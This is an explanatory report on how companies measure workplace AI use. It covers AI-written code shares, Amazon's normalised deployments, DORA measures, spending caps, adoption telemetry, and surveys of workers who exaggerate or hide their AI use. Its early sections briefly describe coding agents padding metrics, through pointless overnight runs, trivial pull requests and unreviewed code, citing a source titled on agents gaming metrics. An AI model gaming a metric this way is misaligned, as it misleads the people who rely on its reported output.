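Other published figures use different measures. Satya Nadella said in April 2025 that AI had written 20–30% of the code in some Microsoft projects, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. Meta wanted 55% of code changes in certain groups to be "agent-assisted" by the end of 2025. On a loose reading, a 100-line change would qualify even if an agent wrote only one line. In a survey by the code-quality company Sonar, 1,149 people who write code or manage developers estimated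 that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

Even within one team, the share depends on how the company treats lines that people edit or delete. Suppose an AI assistant produces 80 lines of a 100-line commit and the developer types the other 20. The developer edits 30 of the AI lines before committing. Over the next month, the team deletes 16 of the unedited AI lines and two of the typed lines.

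| What counts as AI-written | Lines | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the assistant produced | 80 of 100 | 80% |
| Only lines that nobody edited | 50 of 100 | 50% |
| Unedited lines still there a month later | 34 of 82 | 41% |

In this example, the team deletes AI lines at twice the rate of human ones, which is realistic. Seven (2026), in *When the Agent Games Your Metric*, cites an analysis of 211 million lines in which AI-generated code had 1.8 to 2.5 times the turnover of human-written code. Seven, who used to run Amazon's AI coding assistant, suggests treating a ratio above 1.5 as a sign that nobody is really checking the agents' work. But if 1.8 is at the low end of normal, almost every company would exceed that threshold. A rise in a company's own ratio would be a better warning. Some turnover is harmless, because developers may use AI to try a quick version they expect to replace.

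The share can also rise without AI taking over any human work. If developers type 1,000 lines as before and an agent adds 3,000 lines of tests and comments, AI has written 75% of the code. Programmers whose ratings depend on the share, like those at the Shenzhen company with an 80% target, could write the code themselves and then ask an assistant to rewrite it. Google's approval rule excludes code that engineers reject, but they can still approve correct code that nobody needed.

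### Google DeepMind's 91%

Huxiu reports that AI made 91.3% of code changes at Google DeepMind as of September 2026. But only 11.9% of requests to merge code were fully autonomous, meaning people gave the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions. In the other 88.1%, people had to set the direction, correct the AI repeatedly or rewrite important parts.

In October the lab reported that AI-written code had not significantly sped up its overall progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of model capability had kept rising at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the lab attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

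The cut-off of three rounds is somewhat arbitrary. It excludes a small fix that needs three quick corrections but counts a large job as autonomous even if it starts with two pages of careful instructions. Engineers could therefore raise the autonomous share by putting more into each message. The 11.9% is still more informative than the 91.3%, because it gives some idea of how much human attention the AI's code needs.

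Huxiu explains the missing speed-up with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the steps you can't speed up limit the speed of the whole process. Suppose a change takes a team 40 hours, including 10 hours of writing code. If AI wrote all the code instantly, the change would take 30 hours, so the team could finish at most a third more changes in the same time. Five extra hours of checking the AI's code would cut the gain to 14%, and 10 extra hours would eliminate it, even though AI wrote 100% of the code. Faster coding also doesn't shorten the months an AI lab has to wait for a large model to train.

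DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more enthusiastic on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This may not contradict the October report, because AI could have kept progress steady while the remaining problems became harder, or progress may have quickened since September. The share of code written by AI can't settle the question, because it would be about 90% either way.

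AI can greatly speed up some jobs. Google said agents and developers working together had completed a complex code migration six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier. Time spent on such a job is a better measure than the share of code written by AI, if the jobs being compared are similar.

### Amazon's normalised deployments

Seven writes that Amazon designed "normalised deployments", its replacement for KiroRank, to measure whether AI-generated code ships and does something useful. A deployment is the release of new or changed software into live use.

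Amazon already used the unit for a broader purpose, which was to calculate its "cost to serve software", the total cost of delivering software divided by the number of units delivered. Bethany Otto, who works on Amazon's tools for developers, explained the calculation in a conference talk transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Each team chooses the unit that suits it best. Teams that build small, independent services count normalised deployments. Teams that build mobile apps or large single programs count pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues review before merging), and others count commits.

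*Quantifying the Impact of Developer Experience*, by Jim Haughwout of Amazon Web Services, describes a unit as work that a team thinks is valuable enough to review, release and support. Amazon normalises deployments, which presumably stops a tiny release from counting as much as a large one, but Haughwout does not explain how. The unit counts releases regardless of who or what wrote the code, so Amazon has to identify AI-written code separately to know how much of it ships.

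Release counts are harder to inflate than token counts, because an agent that runs all night on a pointless task releases nothing. But a team can split one release into two. Unless the normalisation corrects for this, the team's cost per unit halves while customers receive the same software.

That correction matters for Amazon's published results. The company's cost to serve software fell by 15.9% in 2024, and weekly deployments per developer rose by 18.3%. If spending per developer had stayed constant, 18.3% more deployments would have cut the cost of each deployment by 15.5% (1 − 1/1.183). Nearly all of the reported saving could therefore come from the higher count. Haughwout says the improvement was more than an increase in speed, and that may well be true, but the saving is real only if the extra deployments were worth as much as the earlier ones.

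Amazon pairs the cost figure with "tension metrics", which should get worse if teams rush. One is the number of high-severity tickets, which report serious faults. This works if Amazon looks at the total, but if it divides faults by deployments, teams can improve both this metric and the cost figure by splitting releases. A team with 100 releases and 10 serious faults has a fault rate of 10%. If it splits every release in two, the rate falls to 5% with the same number of faults. Amazon's published 32.5% fall in incident-related tickets is measured per deployment.

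Otto also said that comparing each team with its own past makes the measure more resistant to Goodhart's law. This is fairer to teams whose work is naturally slow. Teams may still be tempted to split their releases, but doing so helps only once unless they keep making them smaller. Some splitting is desirable because small releases are easier to check and undo.

Pull-request counts are easier to game because agents can open many requests that colleagues then have to review. Seven cites data from 22,000 developers in which review times rose by 441% in a year and production incidents per pull request more than tripled. These figures don't isolate the effect of AI, but padding the count with trivial requests would have lowered the incident rate, so the increase suggests that the changes had become riskier.

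Counts of software changes will also become harder to interpret as companies automate maintenance. Otto expects Amazon's AI maintenance systems to create millions more changes. Many will probably be useful, but they would raise the count even if no developer did anything differently.

### DORA's advice to use several measures

DORA, Google's research programme on software teams, advises companies to keep the measures they already have. DORA's best-known measures are how often a team releases software, how long a change takes to reach users, how many changes fail and how quickly the team recovers. *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026) recommends combining these with the cost of each accepted change and the amount of code developers have to rework. Its example is Starburst, a data company that ignores token totals and judges AI by DORA's measures, developer speed and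 the time taken to resolve incidents.

Like Luria, Conaway accepts that a token ranking can get reluctant people to try AI. About 30% of developers in DORA's research trusted AI output only a little or not at all. A ranking can also help a company find heavy users with methods worth teaching, but Conaway has heard of developers keeping their best prompts from colleagues to stay ahead, which defeats that purpose.

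DORA calls company-wide token totals "meaningless" and individual scores "harmful", so Conaway suggests looking at token use by team, application or type of task. "Meaningless" goes too far, since a company needs the total to know what AI costs. The case against individual scores is stronger, because they partly measure the team a person belongs to. Amazon analysed tens of thousands of developers over five years and found that those who got through code reviews unusually fast drifted back towards their team's average.

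Using several measures is a good way to guard against fast but careless work. According to Seven, DORA found in 2025 that 38% of teams using AI coding tools released software more often but also had a rising share of changes that failed. A company that counted only releases would have concluded that these teams were doing better.

It is less effective against trivial work. Correcting the wording of a code comment costs little, almost never causes a failure and seldom needs rework, so a team that makes many such corrections can improve its release frequency, failure rate, cost per accepted change and rework rate together. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, also recommends tracking the burden on reviewers, which would help because even a trivial change takes up a colleague's time.

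Salesforce uses "Agentic Work Units", which count the work that agents complete instead of the tokens they use. An agent that runs all night without completing any work adds nothing to the count. But an agent that completes 50 tiny tasks may still score higher than one that completes a single difficult task, depending on how Salesforce defines a unit.

### Spending caps

In mid-2026, AT&T limited some employees' access to GitHub Copilot, and Meta tried to reduce what staff spent on Anthropic's models and other AI tools, according to Constantin.

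When Microsoft tightened its token spending in August, it also changed the default model for internal use to GPT-5.6 Sol, which uses fewer tokens, so employees could keep working at a lower cost.

A spending cap affects a few people far more than others. *Microsoft Tokenmaxxing King Spent $28,000 on AI in a Single Month* (Landymore, 2026) describes a leaked spreadsheet in which about 350 Microsoft employees reported their AI spending. The median was roughly $300 in 28 days, but a few people had spent more than $10,000, and one $28,000. These employees chose to report their spending, so they may not be typical. In this group, a $1,000 cap would not affect the median employee but would cut the top spender's budget by 96%, whether that person was padding their usage or running an expensive project the company needed.

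Caps can therefore distort AI use in the opposite direction from usage targets. Suppose a developer reaches the limit on the 20th of the month, and another $50 of tokens would save two hours of work worth $100 an hour. Enforcing the cap saves the company $50 and costs it $200. The developer might do the work by hand, put it off until next month or drop it. A developer who switches to a personal account gets the work done, but the company's logs wrongly show AI use falling, and its code may end up in a system it doesn't control.

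It is unclear how much useful work caps prevent. Work that employees abandon because of a cap leaves no record, so a lower bill doesn't show that a company has cut only waste. Letting employees exceed the limit if they give a short reason would reduce the problem and show the company what the money is for. Stoller reports that Mimecast gives larger token allowances to employees who earn higher AI certificates. This rewards training, but someone with an advanced certificate may not have much work that needs an agent.

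### Amazon's mixed message

Employees can still be under pressure to use AI when their company caps spending or warns about waste. Amazon's October memo to its engineers, Terkowitz's *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (2026), criticises counts of code changes and reviews as well as token counts. Terkowitz warns that making any of them a target could raise costs or encourage needlessly complicated code. Terkowitz says it is best to judge people by long-term outcomes, but admits that these take time to appear and are hard to separate from other trends.

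The memo also tells engineers that if AI doesn't help with their work, "that is a finding, not a failing", and that they should write down why and tell their colleagues and manager. But Neely (2026), in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*, points out that the memo recommends watching the tenth percentile of AI adoption to find teams that are not embracing the tools, and warns that people who don't adopt AI are falling behind.

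An engineer who reports that AI is no help may therefore be among those managers are watching. Using the tool a little more would be safer than explaining why it doesn't work. Neely argues that employees will then share their doubts only in private, and senior managers will hear mostly good news. Amazon could reduce this risk by excluding from its adoption figures anyone who has documented that AI doesn't help, or by having someone other than their manager read what they wrote.

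### Measuring how deeply people use AI

In August 2026, Young proposed adoption telemetry, which uses logs to estimate how much AI has become part of people's work. It sorts users into five stages.

| Stage | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Notice | Has access but has not used the tool |
| Attempt | Has used it at least once |
| Navigate | Has used it in at least three different weeks |
| Transform | Has used it in at least six weeks, with 12 or more turns in at least 60% of sessions and a task success rate of at least 55% |
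| Embed | Meets the Transform rule and has used it in at least 90% of weeks since first trying it |

Young tested the method on six simulated groups of 167 users, one healthy and five with different problems. In the healthy group and one of the problem groups, at least 98% of people became regular users, so a count of active users would hardly have distinguished the two. But 25% of the healthy group reached the top two stages, compared with nobody in the problem group. The method identified all six groups correctly.

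This is weak evidence that it would work in a real company, because Young designed the simulated groups and the thresholds together. Young acknowledges that the test therefore cannot validate the thresholds. There is no evidence yet that 12 turns mark the point where someone's work has changed. A long session could also mean the person is struggling.

Many companies could not calculate the upper stages. The Transform rule needs a record of whether each task succeeded, and the data that administrators can export from seat-licence assistants usually lacks one. The method also gives wrong results when agents start work on a schedule. Someone who has successfully handed a weekly report to an agent will send fewer requests, which the method would count as a decline.

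Young argues that regular use with real success is hard to fake, but the published thresholds are not very demanding. The method needs at least 60 days of data, or about nine weeks. An employee who held one session a week with 12 short messages would reach the highest stage after sending 108 messages, as long as the system recorded most of the sessions as successful. That is less than a month's halved quota at the Chinese medical-device company.

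Individual employees would have little reason to game the measure, because Young's method reports results only for groups of at least 50 people, which also protects their privacy. Managers would still have a reason to encourage long weekly sessions if their targets depended on the group's score, and Young warns that the measure would get worse if companies used it that way.

### Reviewing results

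Mimecast ties bonuses partly to the company's results, so employees cannot meet the targets with filler prompts. Tim Seamans, who leads its AI programme, told Stoller that the targets do not require AI but are "almost unachievable" without rethinking how people work.

They also have little individual influence on it. Suppose a company of 1,000 people shares 10% of any extra profit equally among its staff. An employee who uses AI to raise profit by $10,000 receives $1. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, weak incentives are better when a company cannot measure an important part of the job. Such a small reward may therefore be acceptable, but it won't persuade many reluctant people to learn a new tool.

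Individual reviews at Mimecast therefore matter more, and they rely on whether a manager thinks someone has an "AI-native mindset". An employee could create that impression by talking enthusiastically about AI and keeping a respectable usage figure. A manager could instead ask for one piece of work that AI improved and check it with the colleague or customer who received it. That would be harder to fake and would not require usage reports on each person.

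Mimecast is sensible not to reward time savings. Otto said that when Amazon added up the small savings attributed to different improvements, the total often exceeded 100% of developers' time.

How a company sets up each measure affects how much work it takes to check and how much it intrudes on employees. The table assumes that companies measure code and releases by team.

| Measure | What it counts | Cheapest way to fake it | Cost of checking | Intrusion on employees |
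|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written code | Lines or changes credited to AI | Have AI rewrite finished code | Moderate, since someone must trace edits and deletions | Moderate, because it needs records of how people write code |
| Pull requests | Proposed code changes | Split one change into several | Moderate, since someone must read a sample | Low |
| Normalised deployments | Releases, with some adjustment | Split releases in ways the adjustment misses | Moderate, since someone must compare what each release contains | Low |
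| DORA's measures | Speed, failures, cost and rework | Add trivial changes that never fail | Moderate, since the company must combine several records | Low |
| Spending caps | Money spent on company accounts | Move work to a personal account | Low for the bill, high for lost work | Moderate, because the company tracks each person's spending |
| Adoption telemetry | Regular, long and successful use | Hold one padded session a week | High, since someone must verify that tasks succeeded | Moderate, because it uses individual logs but reports on groups |
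| Reviews of results | What a person or company achieved | Credit AI with ordinary work | High, since managers must investigate claims | Low, unless managers also receive usage reports |

For software teams, DORA's measures, combined with an occasional check for trivial changes, look like the best of these options for routine use. They are fairly cheap and don't require the company to monitor individuals. But even a real improvement in them doesn't prove that AI caused it, because a team may have hired better people or had an easier quarter.

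### Comparing teams at random

To find out what AI contributed, a company can give it to some teams before others and compare their results. AWS's *Measuring the Impact of AI Assistants on Software Development* (2025) recommends this, using measures such as value to the business, customers' waiting time and software reliability.

The company should choose the teams by lottery, because volunteers may already be more productive. It should compare results that it records anyway, and nobody's pay or rating should depend on the comparison. Employees then have no reason to send filler prompts, because the comparison doesn't measure how much AI they use. The same method can test a spending cap. If capped teams spend less and deliver as much as the others, the cap is probably cutting waste.

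In a staggered rollout, every team eventually gets the tool, but a lottery decides the order. This is easier to justify to staff, and it gives the company several comparisons instead of one. The company should compare each new group with teams still waiting for the tool, because teams that already have it may still be learning to use it.

The main difficulty is having enough teams. Suppose AI raises output by 10%, and the standard deviation of output between teams is 30% of the average. A company would need about 140 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If it adjusts for each team's earlier output, and this closely predicts later output (a correlation of 0.8), about 50 teams in each group are enough. Companies with fewer teams could still detect a large effect, or pool their results with other companies.

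Teams still waiting for the tool may use AI on personal accounts, which would make the tool look less useful than it is. Managers who chose the tool may want a favourable result, so the company should fix the end date in advance and have someone else analyse the results. The company can use the average result for all the teams that received the tool to decide whether to keep paying for it, but not to rate individual employees.

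## Workers who exaggerate or hide their AI use

Usage logs miss whatever employees do on personal accounts, so many companies also ask employees how much they use AI. Some employees overstate their use because their manager expects them to use AI. Others hide it because colleagues might think less of them, or because the company has banned the tool. Surveys suggest that both habits are common, but they don't measure either precisely, and most of their sponsors sell software or services to employers.

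### Exaggerating use, skill and benefit

Visier, which sells software for analysing workforce data, published a survey of 1,000 US workers in September 2026. *Faking it* (McEachran, 2026) reports that 48% of them admitted exaggerating their AI usage or expertise to colleagues or leaders. The question combined usage and expertise, so this figure includes people who use AI every day and exaggerate only their skill. The share who admitted overstating their use could therefore be well below 48%.

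By October the survey had led to headlines about people pretending to use AI, such as PCWPlus' *A dolgozók úgy tesznek, mintha használnák az AI-t, hogy lenyűgözzék a főnöküket* ("Workers pretend to use AI to impress their boss"). A day later Hale (2026) published the similarly titled *Employees are faking using AI at work to impress their bosses*, which probably covers the same survey rather than adding new evidence.

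An older survey, conducted in June 2025 by the recruitment company Howdy.com, asked directly about faking AI use. It questioned 1,047 full-time workers who said they used AI. According to the company's *AI Productivity Statistics*, 16% sometimes pretended to use AI, and 22% felt pressured to use it in situations they were unsure about. The 16% doesn't show how much reported use is fake, because pretending once a year counts the same as pretending every week. The survey also left out anyone who said they did not use AI, including people who tell their boss that they do.

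Surveys that ask only about AI skills differ widely in how many people admit to exaggerating. TD Bank found that 32% of Canadians had overstated their AI abilities at work, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Nearly 1 in 3 Canadians admit to exaggerating AI skills at work*. GCheck's *63% of Workers Admit to Exaggerating AI Skills* (2026) reports a figure of 63% among 1,500 US workers. Pluralsight found 79% among technology workers, according to HRTech Cube's *79% of Tech Pros Fake AI Knowledge, Pluralsight Study Finds*.

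GCheck sells employee screening and Pluralsight sells training, so both gain if employers worry about bluffing. Miami Herald's *The AI skills bubble* reports that 64% of workers in GCheck's survey said their employer had never tried to verify their claims, a finding that could also help GCheck sell screening. The bank has less to gain from such worries and found the lowest figure, although the surveys also covered different countries and occupations.

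Some of the figures have little to do with AI. Tilo (2026), in *Millions of employees are 'faking it' at work under AI pressure*, reported that 36% of the US labour force had exaggerated their knowledge, skills or experience, but the survey, by the staffing firm Addison Group, covered skills of any kind. Hale (2026), in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, reported in November that employees were lying about how much AI had helped them. This would inflate estimates of time saved but not counts of users.

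Exaggeration may be declining. In an annual survey by WalkMe, which sells software that helps employees use other software, the share of respondents who admitted pretending to know about AI in a meeting fell from 45.2% in 2025 to 28.3% in August 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The fall is somewhat surprising because mandates spread during that year. Perhaps fewer people need to pretend. In WalkMe's *The AI Confidence Trap* (2026), 90% of people who used AI at work felt confident with it, though only 24.6% said it worked on the first try.

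All these people admitted to a survey company that they had misled someone at work. An employee who exaggerates to a manager may well answer an anonymous survey accurately. Exaggeration therefore probably distorts the figures a company collects from named employees, such as self-assessments for performance reviews, more than it distorts anonymous surveys of AI adoption.

### Hiding AI use

The largest survey of hidden use is the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), which covered more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. In the survey, 57% of employees admitted using AI in "non-transparent ways", such as presenting AI-generated content as their own or hiding that they had used it. The fieldwork began in November 2024, before Shopify's memo and the mandates that followed.

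The 57% figure for workers who hide their AI use includes people who did so "rarely", so it does not measure habitual hiding. On each of the two questions behind it, only about 40% said "sometimes" or more often. The figure also appears to cover only AI users. Since 27% of employees never used AI intentionally at work, 57% of users would be about 42% of all employees. However, the University of Melbourne and KPMG warn that people may have under-reported such behaviour even in an anonymous survey.

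Later surveys used other definitions. Lichtenberg (2025) reported that 48.8% of respondents to WalkMe's 2025 survey of just over 1,000 US workers had hidden their AI use to avoid judgement. Euronews (2026) reported that 39% of respondents to a September 2026 survey by the company Use.AI had handed in AI-assisted work without saying so, and 30% had let others praise them for work that AI had mostly done. Failing to mention AI is a weak form of hiding, since most workplaces do not ask employees to disclose it and few people mention using other tools, such as spellcheckers.

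By contrast, in a spring 2026 survey of 1,006 US office workers by the software company Atlassian, nearly 80% said they were entirely open about AI with managers and colleagues. Attitudes may have relaxed since 2024, but both results could also be true of the same people, since someone who is generally open about AI may still have kept quiet about it once or twice.

Employees who hide their AI use from other people may also still appear in the company's usage logs. The logs count an employee who secretly drafts emails with the company's own assistant, but miss one who openly uses a free chatbot. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, 70% of employees who used AI at work used free public tools, and only 42% used tools their employer provided. Much of the use that logs miss may therefore not be secret.

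Bans make the logs even less informative. In a PagerDuty survey reported in *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026), two-thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using banned AI tools. The University of Melbourne and KPMG found that improper use, such as putting company information into a public tool, was most common where the employer had banned generative AI (67%), compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. These findings suggest that a company with a ban should not take an empty log to mean that nobody uses AI. The higher rate under bans doesn't prove that bans cause misuse, because companies may ban AI after discovering a problem, and employees without a policy have fewer rules to break.

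Many employees do not know their company's rules on AI use. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (Verì, 2026) describes interviews at a software company where 59 of 65 employees either knew of no AI policy or were unclear about its details. Employees who are unsure of the rules may keep quiet about using AI to be safe.

### What employees risk by being open

Atlassian tested how office workers judge a colleague who admits to using AI. It showed 961 people the same email summarising a business proposal, with a short note on how the colleague had produced it. When the note mentioned AI, participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a high-profile project.

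Atlassian also says participants rated AI users as "10x lazier". This is less informative than the 24-point drop because a ratio means little without the starting level. If 2% of people called the colleague lazy when the note didn't mention AI, 20% would be enough for a tenfold increase.

When the note said AI had helped to support the team and the client, 51% of participants would recommend the colleague, compared with 43% when it said AI had saved time. Colleagues who gave either reason did clearly worse than those who did not mention AI. But participants whose own teams celebrated AI rated AI users as almost no lazier than others, and as more efficient. Atlassian did not assign participants to those teams at random, so the people on them may already have liked AI.

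In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) studied what workers do when they expect to be judged. Almog paid 450 freelancers from the online marketplace Upwork $10 each to sort images. They gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. A personnel specialist would then help decide which 30% to invite back at double the pay. The specialist saw how accurate each worker had been and, for a randomly chosen group, also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

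Workers adopted the AI's recommendation in 30.5% of cases when their choice was private and 26.2% when the specialist judging them could see it. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%, even though they knew the specialist had instructions to judge them only on how accurate they would be at the same AI-assisted task. Telling workers that the specialist knew about their strong track record did not help.

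The workers' fears were realistic. When Almog rehired some of them to rate one another, they marked people down slightly more for accepting three extra AI recommendations than for getting one answer wrong, even though their pay depended on choosing an accurate partner. Workers mainly feared that relying on AI would make them look unsure of their judgement. In a companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), Almog found that people relied less on AI when others could see them using it, even when no money or reputation was at stake.

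Accepting a suggested image label is a narrow kind of AI use, and the effect may be smaller or larger for someone drafting a report. But the experiment shows that monitoring can reduce real use as well as honest reporting. Employees respond to what they think the person watching wants to see, so visibility can also raise usage figures, as it did at Meta and Amazon, where high use brought titles and badges.

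In interviews, people describe hiding their AI use from some people and disclosing it to others. In *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), computing students described closing tabs or dimming their screens to hide AI from classmates and instructors. Eight of the 19 were comfortable telling close friends or people who already used AI openly. Some respondents in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) would tell colleagues but not clients. A lecturer in the same study would not share a failed AI experiment with colleagues who were "in love with AI". In a survey, staff in that lecturer's department would probably report their successes with AI and leave out such failures.

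### Asking indirectly

People who are reluctant to admit using AI may be willing to estimate how many of their colleagues use it, so researchers can make the question less embarrassing by asking about peers. If those estimates are much higher than the use people report for themselves, some respondents may be hiding their own. Almog cites a university survey by Ling and Imas (2025), who concluded that people under-report AI use to give a socially acceptable answer.

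The gap can also arise without concealment. *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations* (2023) found that people expected others to use AI communication tools more than they would themselves. People also guess from their own experience. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) found that people who used chatbots to write messages thought the practice was more common than non-users did. It also found that people thought their friends and close colleagues used chatbots this way less than the general population did, so the size of the gap depends on which "peers" the question mentions.

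Another flaw in asking people what they have witnessed is that several people can report the same person's misuse. If one person in a team of ten misuses AI and the other nine notice, 90% of the team can truthfully report having seen it. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, 47% admitted using AI inappropriately and 63% had seen or heard of others doing so, but the 63% is not an estimate of how many people misuse AI.

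A list experiment estimates hidden AI use without asking workers to guess about others. Researchers give one random group four harmless statements, such as "I worked from home last week", and ask only how many are true. A second random group gets the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I used AI last week without telling my manager". If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, the sensitive statement is true for about 40% of the second group, although nobody has revealed which statements applied to them. If only 25% of a third group say yes when asked directly, the direct question misses about 15 percentage points of hidden use.

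List experiments give imprecise estimates, however. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of one statement, the 95% confidence interval for that 15-point gap would run from about 2 to 28 points. A survey the size of Visier's would be too small to reveal much. But a large employer could run a useful list experiment, and could test for exaggeration the same way by adding the statement "I told my manager I had used AI when I had not".

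### Comparing answers with records

Indirect questions help only if people know how much they use AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compared how people predicted they would complete small tasks with how they actually did. Almost nobody predicted using AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% did. Actual use was significantly higher than predicted on eight of 12 easy tasks and three of 12 difficult ones. The study tested predictions rather than memory, but people who use AI this casually may also forget having done so.

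In a data-donation study, people give researchers a copy of their chat history, which can include personal accounts that no employer sees. For *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) collected 140,000 prompts from 52 people, or about 2,700 each. The participants underestimated how often they asked AI to make personal judgements and decisions for them, and reports on their use often surprised them. The study covered personal questions, so it doesn't show how badly employees would misjudge how much they use AI for work. Still, managers should be cautious about asking staff to describe a year of AI use from memory.

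People have much less to forget after a short, supervised task. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 students up to 35 minutes to study a topic and write an essay. They tracked AI use through observers in the room, ChatGPT logs and the students' own reports. About 70% of those allowed to use AI did so, compared with almost none of those forbidden to. Students in the first group had explicit permission and a ChatGPT account already open, so they had little reason to hide their use, but few employees report their AI use under such conditions.

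The wording of a survey question can affect reported AI use as much as employees' honesty does. At Verì's software company, 36 of 65 employees rated their AI use 4 or 5 on a frequency scale from 0 to 5, where 5 meant most working days. On one team, whose form labelled the scale differently, 31 of 33 gave those ratings. The team may really have used AI more, but the different labels make it impossible to say how much more. The answers were also not anonymous, because a member of staff conducted every interview by video.

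### Which way the errors run

Whether employees overstate or understate their AI use when asked depends on what they think will happen to them if they report high use. The likely effects of these expectations on usage logs are often different.

| Situation | What employees tell the employer | What the company's logs show |
|---|---|---|
| AI use counts in reviews or towards a quota | Too much use | Too much, if employees add filler |
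| Colleagues or clients look down on AI | Too little use | Roughly the right amount, unless people switch to personal accounts |
| The company bans AI | Too little use | Almost nothing, because use moves elsewhere |
| Employees expect time saved to bring more work | Too little use or benefit | Roughly the right amount on company tools |

The evidence for the first row is suggestive but correlational. McEachran reports that Andrea Derler, who leads research at Visier, says employees are more likely to exaggerate their AI use if their employer has a mandate or if they feel it judges their performance by how they engage with AI. However, employers may impose mandates where staff were already exaggerating. The experiments by Atlassian and Almog provide better evidence that stigma reduces AI use and disclosure. There is little direct evidence for the last row, although 13% of workers in Visier's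 survey named higher performance expectations among their concerns.

Several of these pressures can affect the same company. In SHRM's *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026), 45% of entry-level and early-career workers reported pressure to use AI. A junior employee might exaggerate their AI use to a manager who wants adoption and hide it from a client who is paying for human work. One participant in *Would I regret being different?* (2025) chose AI because everyone else at the company seemed to use it, while another worried about being judged for using it. No single correction to survey results, such as adding ten points, would be right for both a software company with a leaderboard and a law firm with a ban.

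An employer can find out whether its staff are more inclined to exaggerate or to hide their AI use by asking two randomly chosen groups the same question, with one group answering by name and the other anonymously. If the named group reports more AI use, employees are probably exaggerating to please their managers. If it reports less, they are probably hiding it. The anonymous group must believe that nobody can trace their answers, so an outside organisation should collect them. Both groups will still misremember how much they use AI, and the employer would need volunteers willing to share their chat histories to correct for that.

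## Time employees say they save and time that is measured

Companies often justify the cost of AI by the hours it saves, but they have no record of how long a task would have taken without it, so employees have to estimate. Even honest estimates can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI had cut the time they needed by 20%, when it had added 19%. The tools have improved greatly since then, but it is unclear whether people now judge their own savings any better.

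### How to calculate hours saved

The usual calculation is:

minutes saved per day × working days × users × hourly pay

The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that Copilot saved UK civil servants an average of 26 minutes a day by their own estimates, which would be 13 working days per person over a full year. Towards the end of a three-month trial at 12 government organisations, 7,115 civil servants chose a range for how much time Copilot saved them each day. The Government Digital Service calculated the average from the midpoint of each range, but counted everyone in the top range ("more than an hour") as saving 60 minutes.

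If the trial's 20,000 licence holders work 220 days a year and an hour of their time costs £25, they save 1.9 million hours a year, worth about £48 million. If the hourly cost is 5% too high, that value is also 5% too high, but the number of minutes saved per day is far less certain than the hourly cost.

| Assumption about time saved | Minutes per day | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone saves the survey average | 26 | £48 million |
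| The fifth of licence holders who were inactive save nothing | 21 | £39 million |
| People who did not answer the survey save nothing | 9 | £17 million |
| Each recorded Copilot action saves six minutes | 7 | £13 million |

The 21-minute assumption is quite realistic. According to the usage logs, about 80% of licence holders had used Copilot in the previous 30 days, but only 2% of survey respondents said they had not used it at all, so respondents were probably keener users than average. The nine-minute figure is too pessimistic, since some of those who ignored the survey surely found Copilot useful.

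The last row replaces the survey answer with an assumed saving per action. It uses a count from the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), where the average licence holder performed 1.14 Copilot actions per working day. At that rate, each action would have to save 23 minutes for the daily saving to reach 26 minutes. That is possible for a summary of a long meeting, but not for a short email.

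The survey's answer ranges also introduced errors in both directions. Counting the top range as 60 minutes understates the time saved by anyone who gained two hours. But the lowest option was "none or less than 5 minutes", so people whom Copilot slowed down could not report it. If one person saves 20 minutes and another loses 20, the true average is zero, but the average from this survey would be 10 minutes or more. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, warns of a similar problem with positively worded questions, which can record a bad outcome as mere disagreement.

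Assuming a fixed saving per action is especially misleading when employees have a usage quota, because filler queries then count as time saved. At six minutes per query, someone who sent 200 queries to meet the Chinese medical-device company's target would appear to save 20 hours a month. If 62 of those queries were filler, more than six of the hours would not have been saved, and the employee would have lost time sending the filler.

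### What two UK evaluations found

The Department for Business and Trade took part in the cross-government trial but also ran its own evaluation, and the two sets of conclusions sound very different.

| | Cross-government trial | Department for Business and Trade |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Responses | 7,115 survey replies | 300 one-week diaries |
| What people estimated | Time saved on a typical day | Time each task took, and would have taken without Copilot |
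| Corrections | None reported | Unused output and extra tasks |
| Tests under observation | None reported | 11 people |
| Main finding | 26 minutes saved a day | Small savings on most tasks, but no robust evidence of higher productivity |

The department asked whether people had used Copilot's output and whether they would have done the task without it. If the answer to either question was no, it counted the time spent as a loss. The average saving across the 15 kinds of task in its results, weighted by how often people recorded them, was about 63 minutes per task before any correction. Correcting for unused output lowers this to 53 minutes, and also correcting for extra tasks lowers it to 27. More than half of the apparent saving therefore came from work that nobody used or that people did only because they had Copilot.

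Even after these corrections, the diaries imply savings of about two hours a week per respondent, or 24 minutes a day. The department warns against comparing its findings with those of other departments, and its diaries came from a small, mostly volunteer group. Still, the two evaluations report nearly the same perceived time savings and differ mainly in the conclusions drawn from them.

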